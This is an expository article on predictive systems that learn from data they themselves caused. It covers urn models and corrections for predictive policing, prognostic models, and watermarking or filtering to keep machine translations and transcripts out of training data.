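# Discounting the Data a Predictive System Causes Itself, and Choosing the Weights

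## How a predictive system comes to learn from its own effects

A predictive system is software that uses records of past cases to estimate something nobody knows yet, such as which streets will see burglaries tonight, which patients will need a hospital bed within the year, or how a person would translate a sentence. Its operators usually retrain it from time to time on new records, some of which are different because people acted on the system's earlier output. This cycle is called a *feedback loop*. Much of the research on it is called "performative prediction", meaning prediction that alters what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) surveys 84 works on performative prediction.

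A *self-induced observation* is a record that would be missing or different if the system had not produced its output. Most of the difficulty in identifying one comes from having to compare what happened with what would have happened without that output. A burglary may be in the police log because software sent an officer down that street or because the owner phoned, and the two entries look alike if the log doesn't include the reason.

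One proposed remedy is to give such records less weight the more the system caused them. How to do that depends on which of three routes the system's influence took into the record.

### Patrols, warnings and translations

Software sends police officers to a district, the officers find crime there, and the crime goes into the log used to train the next version. The crimes are real, but similar crimes in a district without a patrol may go unrecorded. This is a *selection effect*, in which the system's output determines where people look and therefore which existing facts enter the record. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives lending and hiring as further cases. A bank finds out whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, and an employer finds out how good a candidate is only after hiring them.

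In an *outcome effect*, the prediction changes the event it was meant to predict. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe a model that forecasts a dangerous fall in blood pressure within six hours. Doctors see the warning and prevent the fall with fluids and hydrocortisone, so the warning looks like a false alarm in the data. An outcome effect can also make a prediction come true. In a case they imagine, a model gives transplant patients with lung failure a 9% chance of survival, the hospital reserves its blood-oxygenating machines for patients above 10%, and the patients die without one. After retraining, the model gives similar patients a 0% chance of survival.

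Scotland's SPARRA score is exposed to this problem. It estimates the risk of emergency hospital admission in the next twelve months for almost the whole population, and family doctors can look it up. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version, which was built from records of 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already act on the third. Suppose some condition raised the old score, and doctors followed up those patients and kept them out of hospital. The condition would look harmless in the new training data. The new version would then underestimate the risk of the patients whom the old one had helped, and might draw care away from them. Liley and colleagues raise this as a hazard but did not measure its size. Pagan and colleagues add that a changed outcome creates a feedback loop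 only if someone reuses it, for instance as training data.

*Copied output* is the system's own product entering the training data as if a person had made it. For example, a website publishes pages translated by a free online service, and a program that searches the web for matching texts in two languages later collects them as human translations. Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues warned in *Watermarking the Outputs of Structured Prediction* (2011) that training on such pages reinforces the errors of earlier versions of the system. Of the Tagalog–English text they had collected, 50.6% came from pages with a built-in translation module. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) found that machine translations dominate the translated content in less widely used languages, and *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one subject area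 or translation system often fail on another.

The routes can overlap. During a single shift, a patrol may find some crimes (a selection effect) and deter others (an outcome effect).

### What a weight can and cannot do

Training usually means adjusting a model until its total error over all the records is as small as possible. A *weight* is the number that multiplies one record's contribution to that total:

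$$\text{total error} = w_1\ell_1 + w_2\ell_2 + \dots + w_n\ell_n$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error on record $i$ and $w_i$ is that record's weight. If every weight is one, this is ordinary training. A record with weight two counts as if it appeared twice, and a record with weight zero does not count.

With a selection effect, each record is accurate but the number of records is misleading. The weight therefore has to correct for the *exposure probability*, which is the chance that anyone looked at the case, given the system's choice. A crime recorded in a heavily patrolled district should count for less than one recorded in a district that officers seldom visit, but its weight should not be zero, because the record is accurate. Weighting can't correct for a district that officers never enter, because there are no records to weight.

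An outcome effect is harder to correct for. The record is again accurate, but it shows how the patient fared after the warning, while the operators want the *baseline rate*, which is how often the event would occur without the system's influence. If treatment prevented an emergency, giving that patient's record half the weight does not restore the emergency to the data. Weighting can help only if the data also include similar untreated patients who can stand in for the treated ones.

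A copied machine translation contains almost no new evidence of how people translate, so a weight at or near zero makes sense. The main difficulty is then recognizing the copies, and Venugopal and colleagues proposed hiding a statistical signal in each translation to make this possible. A machine translation that a human editor has corrected belongs somewhere between a copy and a new human translation.

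### An urn with two districts

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the selection effect with a simple urn model. A precinct has one officer and two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning someone draws a ball at random, and the officer goes to A if it is red and to B if it is black. The drawn ball always goes back into the urn, and if the officer comes across a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes in with it. The share of red balls is therefore both the system's estimate of A's share of the crime and the chance that the officer goes to A the next day. Each discovered crime adds one ball, so every record has weight one.

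The model's assumptions are favorable to the police. The officer discovers crime at its true rate in either district and has no prejudice about where to look. The goal is for each district's share of the patrols to match its share of the crime. The model leaves out deterrence.

Suppose first that a visit to either district turns up a crime with the same probability, so each should get half the patrols. In the long run, the urn settles on a random share drawn from $\text{Beta}(n_r, n_b)$, where $n_r$ and $n_b$ are the starting counts of red and black balls. The beta distribution is a standard family of distributions over the numbers from 0 to 1. A lower crime rate slows the settling but does not change the distribution of final shares. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. With 300 red and 100 black, A's final share averages 75% and lands between about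 71% and 79% in nineteen runs out of twenty. The result therefore depends largely on luck when the starting record is small and on the contents of the old log when it is large, no matter how many years of patrols follow. An officer who chose the district by tossing a fair coin would find out that the two have the same crime rate.

Now let a visit to A turn up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11%. A should get 10/21 of the patrols, or 47.6%. Start from equal shares. On average 47.6% of the first new balls are red, which is exactly right. But they go into the urn, the share of red drops below half, the officer visits A less often, and the next new balls are less than 47.6% red. If $x$ is A's current share of the patrols, its expected share of the new records is

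$$\frac{0.10\,x}{0.10\,x + 0.11\,(1-x)}$$

and this is smaller than $x$ for every $x$ between 0 and 1. Nothing stops the slide short of zero. Ensign and colleagues prove, from an earlier theorem about urns, that with probability one all the patrols end up in B.

That result describes the limit, which can be very far away. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (2024) describes how, when an urn only ever gains balls of the colour drawn, the two colours grow independently of each other in continuous time. Each grows exponentially at its own crime rate, so B's count grows in proportion to A's count raised to the power 1.1. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and we ignore luck, A's red balls must multiply by 58 and B's black balls by 86 before B holds even 60% of the urn. At one patrol a day, that takes more than 350 years. B reaches 90% only after trillions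 of recorded crimes. With crime rates this close, an operator would not see the runaway in their lifetime. They would see something closer to the equal-rates case, in which old counts and early luck set the patrols.

The runaway happens sooner when the regions' crime rates differ more and when the system discards old data faster. Ensign and colleagues applied the urn model to the two regions of Oakland, California, with the most drug crime on record. They started with 609 and 379 balls, one for each past incident, and added new ones at estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. To imitate software that trains only on recent months, they gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed after every round. This keeps the number of balls small, so each new one changes the regions' shares more. Over 1,000 simulated days, the runs converged on sending all patrols to the busier region, which should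 have had 56.7% of them.

Real police logs also contain crimes that residents phone in. Ensign and colleagues call these *reported incidents*, as opposed to the *discovered incidents* that officers find on patrol. Reports arrive whether or not a patrol is nearby. When the two kinds counted equally, the error shrank considerably but did not disappear. The paper's formula for the long-run share gives the busier Oakland region about 60% of the patrols, instead of the correct 56.7%. For the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, it gives A 46.4% instead of the correct 47.6%. Total runaway is therefore a danger for systems that rely mainly on what patrols discover, as with drug possession, where there is seldom a victim to call the police. Even the smaller error depends on a strong assumption, that residents everywhere report crime in proportion to how much of it there is. Under the same assumption,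 giving discovered incidents zero weight would eliminate the error. Ensign and colleagues instead keep those incidents and discount them by the chance of a patrol.

### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland figures came from an earlier study that started much of this discussion, Lum and Isaac's *To predict and serve?* (2016). Lum and Isaac wanted to compare police records with actual crime. Most crimes have no independent neighbourhood-level count, but drug use can be estimated from survey data. They combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population of Oakland, a simulated set of residents that matches the city's demographics, to estimate how many drug users lived in each square of a grid. They then compared these estimates with the police department's drug-crime records for 2010.

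Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across Oakland, but drug arrests clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard. These two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac then ran the records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of predictive policing software. The algorithm borrows from earthquake research. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate at its location for a while, just as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. For every day of 2011, they noted which squares the algorithm would have flagged for extra patrols. It would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same across the groups.

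In the first simulation, the algorithm passed on the results of past human patrols, but there was no feedback loop because nothing it flagged altered the data. A second simulation added the loop by increasing observed crimes by 20% in every targeted square and including the extra crimes in the data for the following days. Compared with the first simulation, the gap between the predicted crime rate in targeted squares and the rate elsewhere kept widening.

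Critics objected that people do not always use drugs at home, and that PredPol does not forecast drug crime. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that about 65% of the incidents concerned possession, for which a home address is a reasonable stand-in, and that the study used drug crime because an outside measure of it existed. More importantly here, Lum also pointed out that the second simulation does not need the drug-use estimates. If patrols add records where they go, even data that began as a fair sample will drift towards those places.

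The study assumed that patrols inflate the count by 20%, so it shows what would follow from that inflation but not whether it happens. As The Markup (2021) noted, the study involved no actual predictions made for a police force. The same investigation, also published as Gizmodo's *How We Determined Predictive Policing Software Disproportionately Targeted Low-Income, Black, and Latino Neighborhoods* (2021), examined 5.9 million PredPol predictions for 38 American police agencies. Only 11 agencies supplied usable arrest data, and in those, arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same on days with a prediction as on days without one. That is some evidence against a strong loop in those cities, but it is weak because almost no department would release records of whether its officers had followed the predictions. PredPol's founders reported from Los Angeles that arrests of people of colour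 were about as frequent when human analysts picked the hot spots as when the software did. But human analysts often work from the same log, so their choices can create the same loop.

In the Oakland simulation, the right discount is known because Lum and Isaac added the effect themselves. Of every six crimes logged in a targeted square, five would have been logged anyway and one was logged because of the patrol, so counting each as five sixths of a crime would cancel the feedback loop. In a real log that fraction is unknown, and whoever retrains a system on the log still has to decide how much each record should count.

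## Discounting discovered crimes by the chance of a patrol

In a real police log, nobody can identify the one crime in six that a patrol added. Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that works without identifying those crimes. It discounts discovered incidents more heavily where the system was more likely to send the officer to that district that day, a probability the system already calculates.

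### Drawing a second ball

The corrected urn works like the original until the officer finds a crime. Someone then draws a second ball, notes its colour and puts it back. The new record goes into the urn only if the two balls have different colours. If they match, the record is discarded, even though the crime was real.

Let $x$ be district A's share of the balls, and let $\lambda_A$ and $\lambda_B$ be the chances that a visit to A or B turns up a crime. For a red ball to go in, the first ball must be red, the officer must find a crime in A, and the second ball must be black. The chances of adding a red or a black ball on a given day are therefore

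$$P(\text{add red}) = x\,\lambda_A\,(1-x), \qquad P(\text{add black}) = (1-x)\,\lambda_B\,x$$

Both contain the factor $x(1-x)$, which cancels when we work out A's expected share of the new records:

$$\frac{\lambda_A}{\lambda_A+\lambda_B}$$

The current patrol shares cancel out, so for the districts with crime rates of 10% and 11%, 47.6% of new balls are red on average, whether the urn is half red or nine-tenths red. The new balls therefore pull A's share towards 47.6% from above or below, which stops the slide towards B.

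Suppose the officer spends 90% of 1,000 days in A and 10% in B, and a visit to either district turns up a crime 10% of the time. On average the officer discovers 90 crimes in A and 10 in B, so A looks nine times as dangerous in the raw log. A record from A is kept only if the second ball is black, which happens 10% of the time, so about 9 of the 90 remain. A record from B is kept only if the second ball is red, which happens 90% of the time, so about 9 of the 10 remain, and the filtered log has about the same number of crimes from each district.

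That result applies only to new records. The correction leaves the old ones unchanged, and they can dominate for a very long time. In the urn that started with 300 red and 100 black balls, with a crime rate of 10% in both districts, A's share stays near 75% on average without the correction. With the correction, the share moves toward 50%, but reaching 55% takes about 1,600 new balls, or more than 90 years at one patrol a day. An operator who applies the discount but keeps the old log may see almost no change.

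Discarding old data speeds this up. At the Oakland urn's removal rate of 1% a round, half the original balls are gone in 69 days. But the urn then needs enough new balls to replace them. At crime rates of 10%, the corrected urn would shrink to about five balls, and one colour would eventually vanish by chance. The officer would then always go to the same district, and the second ball would always match the first, so every new record would be discarded. Oakland's rates of several incidents a day support an urn of about 160 balls, which makes losing a colour much less likely. In 1,000 simulated runs with those rates, the corrected urns appeared to converge on the right shares.

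### Weighting instead of deleting

Discounting records by deleting them at random wastes data. *Inverse-probability weighting* instead keeps every discovery and weights it by one divided by its exposure probability, which here is the chance of a patrol. In the example, each discovery in A gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each discovery in B gets a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. The 90 discoveries in A then count as 100, and so do the 10 in B. The officer would have expected to find that many crimes in either district by patrolling it on all 1,000 days.

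The method comes from survey statistics. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, dealt with surveys in which some members of a population are more likely to enter the sample than others. Imagine a statistician who wants to know a country's total wheat harvest and visits each large farm with probability 1/2 and each small one with probability 1/50. Every large farm in the sample has to stand for two farms, and every small one for fifty. In general, if $y_k$ is the harvest of farm $k$ and $\pi_k$ is its chance of entering the sample $s$, the estimated total is

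$$\hat{Y} = \sum_{k \in s} \frac{y_k}{\pi_k}$$

The estimate is right on average because farm $k$ contributes $y_k/\pi_k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and zero otherwise, which averages to $y_k$. The textbook chapter *Unequal probability sampling* notes that when every farm has the same chance of selection, the formula reduces to the ordinary sample mean multiplied by the number of farms in the population.

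The formula also needs every $\pi_k$ to be above zero, because no weight can correct for a district that officers never enter. This condition is called *overlap*, or positivity.

Ensign and colleagues describe their second ball as a version of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator that drops records instead of weighting them. With two districts, the two methods agree on average. The second ball keeps 10% of A's discoveries and 90% of B's, a ratio of 1 to 9, and the weights 1.11 and 10 are in the same ratio. But chance affects the result more with deletion. After 1,000 days, A's estimated share of the crime would typically miss the true 50% by about 12 percentage points with deletion and about 8 with weighting. Weighting cannot do much better because only about ten of the discoveries come from B.

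A police department that buys closed software may have no way to attach a weight to a record, but it can usually delete records before feeding in the rest. Deletion loses data, however, and the filtered log no longer shows the level of crime. Nine records in 1,000 days is far below the true rate in either district, so the log is useful only for comparing the districts.

Both methods use the chance of a patrol on the day the crime was discovered. If A had half the patrols last spring and has 90% of them now, a crime discovered there last spring should still get a weight of 2. The department therefore has to save each day's patrol probabilities along with the crimes.

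### Three districts

The second ball gives the right answer with two districts by coincidence. The chance that it has a different colour is $1-x$, which is also the other district's share when there are only two, so the factor $x(1-x)$ is the same for both. With three districts, the factor is not the same for every district.

Suppose three districts have patrol shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The table compares the second-ball rule with a rule that keeps records in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol. The inverse rule keeps every discovery from the least patrolled district and a smaller fraction from the others.

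| District | Patrol share | Fraction kept, second ball | Records per unit of crime, second ball | Fraction kept, inverse rule | Records per unit of crime, inverse rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 1/6 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 1/3 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.10 |

Under the second-ball rule, a crime in A is still more than twice as likely to enter the training data as a crime in C. If the three districts had equal crime, the new records would be split 44%, 39% and 17%. That is closer to equal than the patrol shares were, and if the operators keep retraining, three districts with equal crime eventually get equal patrols.

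When districts have unequal crime, patrols do not match the true shares of crime even in the long run. The patrol shares stop moving when new records arrive in the same proportions as the balls already in the urn. New records for district $i$ arrive in proportion to $\lambda_i x_i (1-x_i)$, so once the shares settle, $\lambda_i(1-x_i)$ must be the same for every district that still has patrols. If the true shares of crime are 50%, 30% and 20%, the patrols settle at about 61%, 35% and 3%. If the true shares are 60%, 30% and 10%, they settle at two thirds, one third and nothing. In the second case, the district with the least crime loses all its patrols, which is the kind of runaway the correction was meant to prevent. This happens even if the patrols start out in exactly the right proportions.

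Ensign and colleagues ran their experiments on pairs of regions. They expected the solution to work for more, though the much smaller probabilities might cause technical difficulties. The inverse weights do work for more than two districts and are a better choice there than the second ball, but small probabilities are a real problem. In a city with hundreds of patrol areas, one area might have a 5% chance of a visit and another a 0.1% chance. A discovery in the first would get a weight of 20 and a discovery in the second a weight of 1,000, so one crime discovered in the second area would count as much as fifty in the first.

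### Crimes that residents report

Residents' reports do not depend on patrols, so a burglary reported by phone has an exposure probability of one and should have a weight of one. Discounting it by the chance of a patrol would create an error in the opposite direction. If residents of A and B each report 100 burglaries while A has 90% of the patrols, the second-ball rule would keep 10 of A's reports and 90 of B's. A system retrained on those reports alone would put 90% of the patrols in B, then 90% in A at the next retraining.

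If nobody discounts anything, the error runs the other way. Ensign and colleagues gave discovered and reported incidents weights that add up to one, and assumed that both kinds occur at the true crime rate. With weights of one half each, reports add $\tfrac12\lambda_A$ to A's count every day on average, and discoveries add another $\tfrac12\lambda_A$ on the days when the officer is there. A therefore gains records in proportion to $\lambda_A(1+x)$ and B in proportion to $\lambda_B(2-x)$. The patrol shares settle where these gains are in the ratio $x$ to $1-x$, which gives

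$$(\lambda_A-\lambda_B)\,x^2 + 2\lambda_B\,x - \lambda_A = 0$$

For the two Oakland regions, with rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, this becomes $0.87x^2 + 5.64x - 3.69 = 0$. Its solutions are 0.599 and −7.08. Only the first can be a share of patrols, and it gives the figure of about 60%, compared with the correct 56.7%. The general solution printed in the paper gives the negative root when A is the busier region, so anyone reusing it should be careful.

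The error depends heavily on the relative weights of discoveries and reports. If discoveries carry 90% of the total weight and reports 10%, the same calculation assigns 78% of the patrols to the busier region.

The simplest remedy is to discount the discoveries and leave the reports alone. Reports and filtered discoveries, and therefore their sum, then add to each district in proportion to its crime rate. Ensign and colleagues also raise the weight of reports from the district the officer did not visit from one half to one, to make up for the discoveries missing there. Under their assumptions, this change would also be enough by itself. Combining it with the second-ball discount, as they prescribe, overcorrects slightly and gives the busier Oakland region 55.2% of the patrols. That is still closer to 56.7% than the uncorrected 60% is, and the 1.5-point gap would be hard to see in a noisy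 simulation.

This discount requires a log that separates reported incidents from discovered ones. If an officer on patrol answers a call from a resident two streets away, the incident should count as reported, because the resident would have called anyway.

### Filtering the input to PredPol

An urn is a long way from commercial software, so Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on PredPol's published algorithm, using the code and Oakland data from Lum and Isaac's study. The algorithm estimates the crime rate in region $r$ at time $t$ as

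$$\lambda_r(t) = \mu_r + \sum_{t_i < t} \theta\,\omega\, e^{-\omega (t-t_i)}$$

Here $\mu_r$ is the region's steady background rate, and the sum is the aftershock effect. The increase from a crime at time $t_i$ fades at a speed set by $\omega$ and adds $\theta$ expected crimes in total. The algorithm estimates these quantities from recorded incidents, without distinguishing crimes that officers discover from crimes that are reported to them. A crime that an officer discovers can therefore raise the forecast through both the background rate and the temporary increase.

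On each simulated day, PredPol trained on the previous 180 days of incidents and predicted a crime rate for each of two regions. A random draw then sent the police to one of them, with chances proportional to the predicted rates, and the simulation generated crimes there at rates estimated from drug-use data. The corrected version left PredPol itself unchanged but added a second random draw to determine whether those crimes entered the training data, with a probability equal to the unvisited region's share of the predicted crime.

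They ran each simulation 300 times for one year, on two pairs of regions. The first was the pair from the urn experiment, with its target of 56.7%. The second paired the busiest region with one picked at random, and the busiest should get 61.0% of the patrols. The second pair is the harder test because its old records were so misleading, with 609 incidents for the busiest region and 7 for the other. That is a ratio of 87 to 1, while the ratio for estimated drug use was only about 1.6 to 1.

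Without the correction, PredPol's predicted shares fluctuated wildly from run to run and did not settle at the right values. With it, they fluctuated around the right values in both pairs. When the researchers repeated the experiment with reported incidents in the data, PredPol still seemed prone to runaway feedback, even with many reports. Filtering the discovered crimes again appeared to bring its predictions to the right shares.

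The corrected predictions were still noisy. Ensign and colleagues take this as a further sign that PredPol's estimates are somewhat uncertain. The filter must also cause some of the noise, because it deletes slightly more than half of all discoveries at the correct split for the first pair, and it keeps or deletes each day's crimes as a block.

The 180-day window matters to this result because, halfway through the year, the misleading old records had all dropped out and PredPol was training only on filtered data. Real departments have used much longer histories. In Los Angeles, PredPol analysed ten years of crime data, according to the Police Commission's inspector general, quoted in Law360 Canada. With a window that long, a department that began filtering today would still be training partly on unfiltered records nine years from now.

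### When the chance of a patrol is unknown or zero

A random draw decided where the simulated police went, so the chance of a patrol was known exactly. It was also never zero. But Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol in normal use as sending officers to the areas with the highest predicted rates, without a random draw. An area at the top of the list then has a patrol probability of one, and an area further down has a probability of zero. Discoveries at the top get a weight of one, which changes nothing, and there are no discoveries from further down to weight. The correction can only work if the department partly randomizes patrols, or if officers depart from the list often enough for someone to estimate their chance of being in each area.

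With several officers, a district's share of the patrols is also no longer the chance that someone visits it. If ten officers choose independently and a district has a 10% share, at least one of them goes there on 65% of days. The right weight depends on what the extra officers find. If a second officer in the same district finds only crimes that the first would have found anyway, the weight should be one divided by 0.65. If each officer finds different crimes, the weight should be one divided by the expected number of visits a day, which is one, so the weight is also one.

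The biggest assumption is still that officers discover crime, and residents report it, in proportion to how much occurs. Ensign and colleagues call this generous and cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime. If the assumption is false, they write, the feedback problem remains and their solutions might stop working. The weights correct for how often officers were in a district, but not for how readily they record an offence once there.

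The model also reduces every crime to a count. It doesn't cover software that uses other information, such as demographics, or account for the possibility that different types of crime, each with its own pattern of discovery and reporting, affect each other's forecasts. The goal of matching patrols to crime is also a choice. The paper justifies it with a hypothetical force that has exactly enough officers to stop all crime, but no city has such a force.

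Deterrence is missing too, and it affects reports and discoveries differently. Suppose each district would have 100 reported crimes in 1,000 days without patrols, and a visit prevents half of that day's crime. If A gets 90% of the patrols and B gets 10%, A has 55 reports and B has 95. At full weight, these reports make A look much safer than B, although the underlying risk is the same. Officers discover half as many crimes per visit in both districts, so the weighted discovery counts are too low but still equal. Counting reports at full weight is therefore safe only when patrols don't prevent much crime.

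The current software is sold as a way to deter crime. PredPol changed its name to Geolitica in 2021, and The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reported that the company would shut down at the end of that year and that another police technology company, SoundThinking, had hired its engineers. SoundThinking's *Form 10-K* for 2024 describes how its ResourceRouter product uses AI to send officers to a chosen spot on their beat, often for 15 minutes, to deter crime there for hours afterwards. SoundThinking still listed ResourceRouter among its products in early 2026.

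## Excluding a translation system's own output from its training data

A sentence that a translation system wrote is easier to weight than a crime that a patrol discovered, because developers can discard the sentence if they can recognize it as the system's output.

In 2011, Venugopal and colleagues, most of them at Google, worked on recognizing such sentences. To estimate the size of the problem, they used a program to match web pages that had the same content in two languages, then searched the pages' source code for plug-ins that translate a page automatically and publish the result. Among pages paired with English, Tagalog had the largest share of such content (50.6%), followed by Hindi (44.5%) and Galician (41.9%). These figures cover only the matched pages and miss any translation that someone pasted in by hand.

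Searching web pages for translation plug-ins can filter out machine-translated text. *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* reports that the developers of ParaCrawl, a large collection of translated web text, said simple rules against common plug-ins remove most of the sentence pairs they collect in less widely used languages. These rules work only if the plug-in's code is still on the page.

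The matching step can make the problem worse. The same study found that LASER, a tool that scores how close two sentences are in meaning, rated machine translations about 2.8 percentage points higher on average than human ones. A program that keeps the best-scoring pairs will therefore favour machine translations, increasing their share of the training data.

### A watermark in the choice of words

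Most sentences have several acceptable translations. Venugopal and colleagues used that freedom to hide a signal, or watermark, in the text itself:

1. The system produces 100 candidate translations of a sentence and ranks them by its own estimate of their quality.
2. A secret hash function turns each candidate into a string of ones and zeros. The same text always gives the same string, but the strings look random, and on average half their bits are ones.
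3. The system publishes a candidate with unusually many ones, provided its estimated quality is close to that of the best candidate.
4. When the developers later find a document on the web, they run its sentences through the same hash function and count the ones. If there are far more than half, they treat the document as their own output and discard it.

To decide what counts as "far more", the developers calculate how often chance alone would produce at least as many ones. For a document with $n$ bits, of which $x$ are ones, that probability is

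$$p = \sum_{i=x}^{n} \binom{n}{i} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

The researchers flagged a document if $p$ was below 0.05, so they expected to flag about 5% of unmarked documents by mistake.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the hash gives each sentence a single bit and that the system always has two equally good candidates. It can publish a sentence with a one unless both candidates have a zero, so on average three quarters of its sentences will have a one. The French documents in the experiments averaged 30 sentences. A marked document with 30 sentences would have 22.5 ones on average, compared with 15 for an unmarked document. At that length, the test flags documents with at least 20 ones, which catches 89% of the marked documents and 4.9% of the unmarked ones. A ten-sentence document needs at least nine ones to be flagged, and only 24% of marked documents would have them. The real hash gives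 longer strings, which helps, but the method still recognizes documents much better than single sentences.

Anyone implementing the watermark should check the direction of the selection rule. The paper's refined formula for signal strength is largest for candidates with few ones, but the test checks for many ones, so the formula has to be reversed.

Editing threatens this scheme because changing one word gives the whole sentence a new, random string. The edit-resistant version separately hashes every run of three, four or five consecutive words. A twelve-word sentence has 27 such runs, and changing a word in the middle affects 12 of them, so the other 15 keep their signal. But common phrases recur throughout a document and contribute the same bits each time, which can bias the count even in human-written text. Including single words made this much worse, so the researchers left out runs shorter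 than three words.

### What the watermark costs and what it catches

The watermark sometimes makes the system publish its second or tenth choice, which may be a worse translation. Venugopal and colleagues measured the loss with BLEU, a standard score that compares a machine translation with a human one by counting the words and phrases they share. Let $p_1$ be the fraction of the machine translation's words that also occur in the human translation, and let $p_2$, $p_3$ and $p_4$ be the same fractions for runs of two, three and four words. Then

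$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \times B \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is a penalty that falls below one if the machine translation is shorter than the human one.

BLEU can give a good translation of a single sentence too low a score. If the human translation is "The committee will meet again on Monday" and the machine translation is "The committee meets again on Monday", the fractions are 5/6, 3/5, 1/4 and 0, so the score is zero although the translation is fine. Researchers therefore calculate BLEU over a whole test set, here about 5,500 sentences for each language. The French system scored 26.45 without the watermark. The researchers accepted a loss of 0.2 points, less than 1% of that score, though BLEU does not measure whether a reader would notice the difference.

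At that loss, the whole-sentence version recognized 85% of the system's own French output, counted in words (its *recall*), and wrongly flagged just under 2% of the unmarked French text. In Arabic, Hindi and Turkish, recall was above 90%, with false positive rates between 2.4% and 5.6%. A cruder version ignored estimated quality and chose whichever of the top two candidates had the stronger signal. It reached almost 90% recall in French but lowered the BLEU score by about 0.4.

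French recall fell to 77% with the edit-resistant version. Its false positive rate in French was 4.7% in one experiment and 7.5% in another. The researchers expected this version to survive light editing but did not test it on edited documents.

The effect of these rates on training depends on how much of the corpus is machine-made. If half of it is the system's own output, about 13% of the text left after filtering with the French whole-sentence rates would still be machine-made. With the edit-resistant version and the higher of its two false-positive rates, the share would be about 20%, so that version is worthwhile only if people edit a lot of the translations before publishing them. Neither version detects translations from another company's system or from before the watermark existed.

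### Machine-made transcripts and Whisper

Speech recognition has the same problem. OpenAI trained its speech recognition system Whisper on 680,000 hours of online audio with transcripts, as Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022) describe in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*. Many online transcripts come from older speech recognition programs, and the researchers did not want Whisper to learn what they called "transcript-ese". They also cited evidence that training on a mix of human and machine-made data can considerably harm translation systems.

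The Whisper researchers had no watermark to look for, so they identified machine-made transcripts by features common in the output of older transcription programs. Many of those programs leave out parts of writing that are hard to hear, such as commas, question marks, paragraph breaks and capital letters. A transcript entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case is very unlikely to be a person's work, and a complete lack of commas is another sign of machine transcription. The researchers removed transcripts with such features, trained a first version of Whisper, and then inspected the sources on which it made the most errors, starting with the large ones. They found machine-made captions that their rules had missed.

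The transcripts this filter targeted came from other systems, so it did not break a feedback loop. A loop became possible once people began publishing Whisper's transcripts. These contain commas and capital letters, so the rules that caught earlier systems' transcripts would miss many of them. *OLMoASR* (2025), which describes a set of open speech recognition models, also treats repeated lines as a sign of a machine-made transcript, and Whisper is known to repeat itself. But every such rule depends on a flaw that a later system may not have. *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection* (2026) calls Whisper's filtering minor and says the effect of filtering on datasets this large remains mostly unexplored.

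OpenAI later used Whisper's own output on purpose. According to the model card of OpenAI's *Whisper large-v3*, the training data consisted of 1 million hours of audio with transcripts of mixed quality and 4 million hours that the previous version had transcribed. The new version made 10% to 20% fewer errors than the previous one across many languages. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the machine-made transcripts, but it shows that the best weight for output known to be the system's own can be above zero. The recordings were new audio, and OpenAI knew which transcripts Whisper had generated.

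### Recognizing machine-made text in 2025 and 2026

Developers who collect text from the web rarely have that knowledge, and they now have much more machine-made text to recognize. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. It estimates that about 24% of pages with enough text to judge contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022.

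They could estimate this share without knowing which pages were machine-made, because they measured how often their detectors were wrong and corrected the total. This correction doesn't help someone filtering a training corpus, who has to decide about each page. They set their main detector, an open version of the product Pangram, to flag only 1% of human-written test texts. On real pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages containing both English and another language. The false alarms clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. The detector also missed more than a quarter of fully AI-written English text and nearly two thirds of machine-made text in other languages.

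Bilingual pages are an obvious place to look for translations, and Visokay and colleagues estimate that 20.2% of them contained AI text in August 2026. If the detector's error rates on English and older pages still apply, about six in ten of the bilingual pages it flags are human-written. The commercial version of Pangram was far more accurate, flagging 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and catching 71% of the machine-made text in other languages.

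Judging more text at once makes detection much more accurate. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Ardi and colleagues, 2026) classified whole websites by running a free detector called Binoculars on 15 pages from each. It wrongly flagged about 0.1% of human-written sites and missed about 1.5% of machine-written ones. With one page per site, it missed about 15% of machine-written sites.

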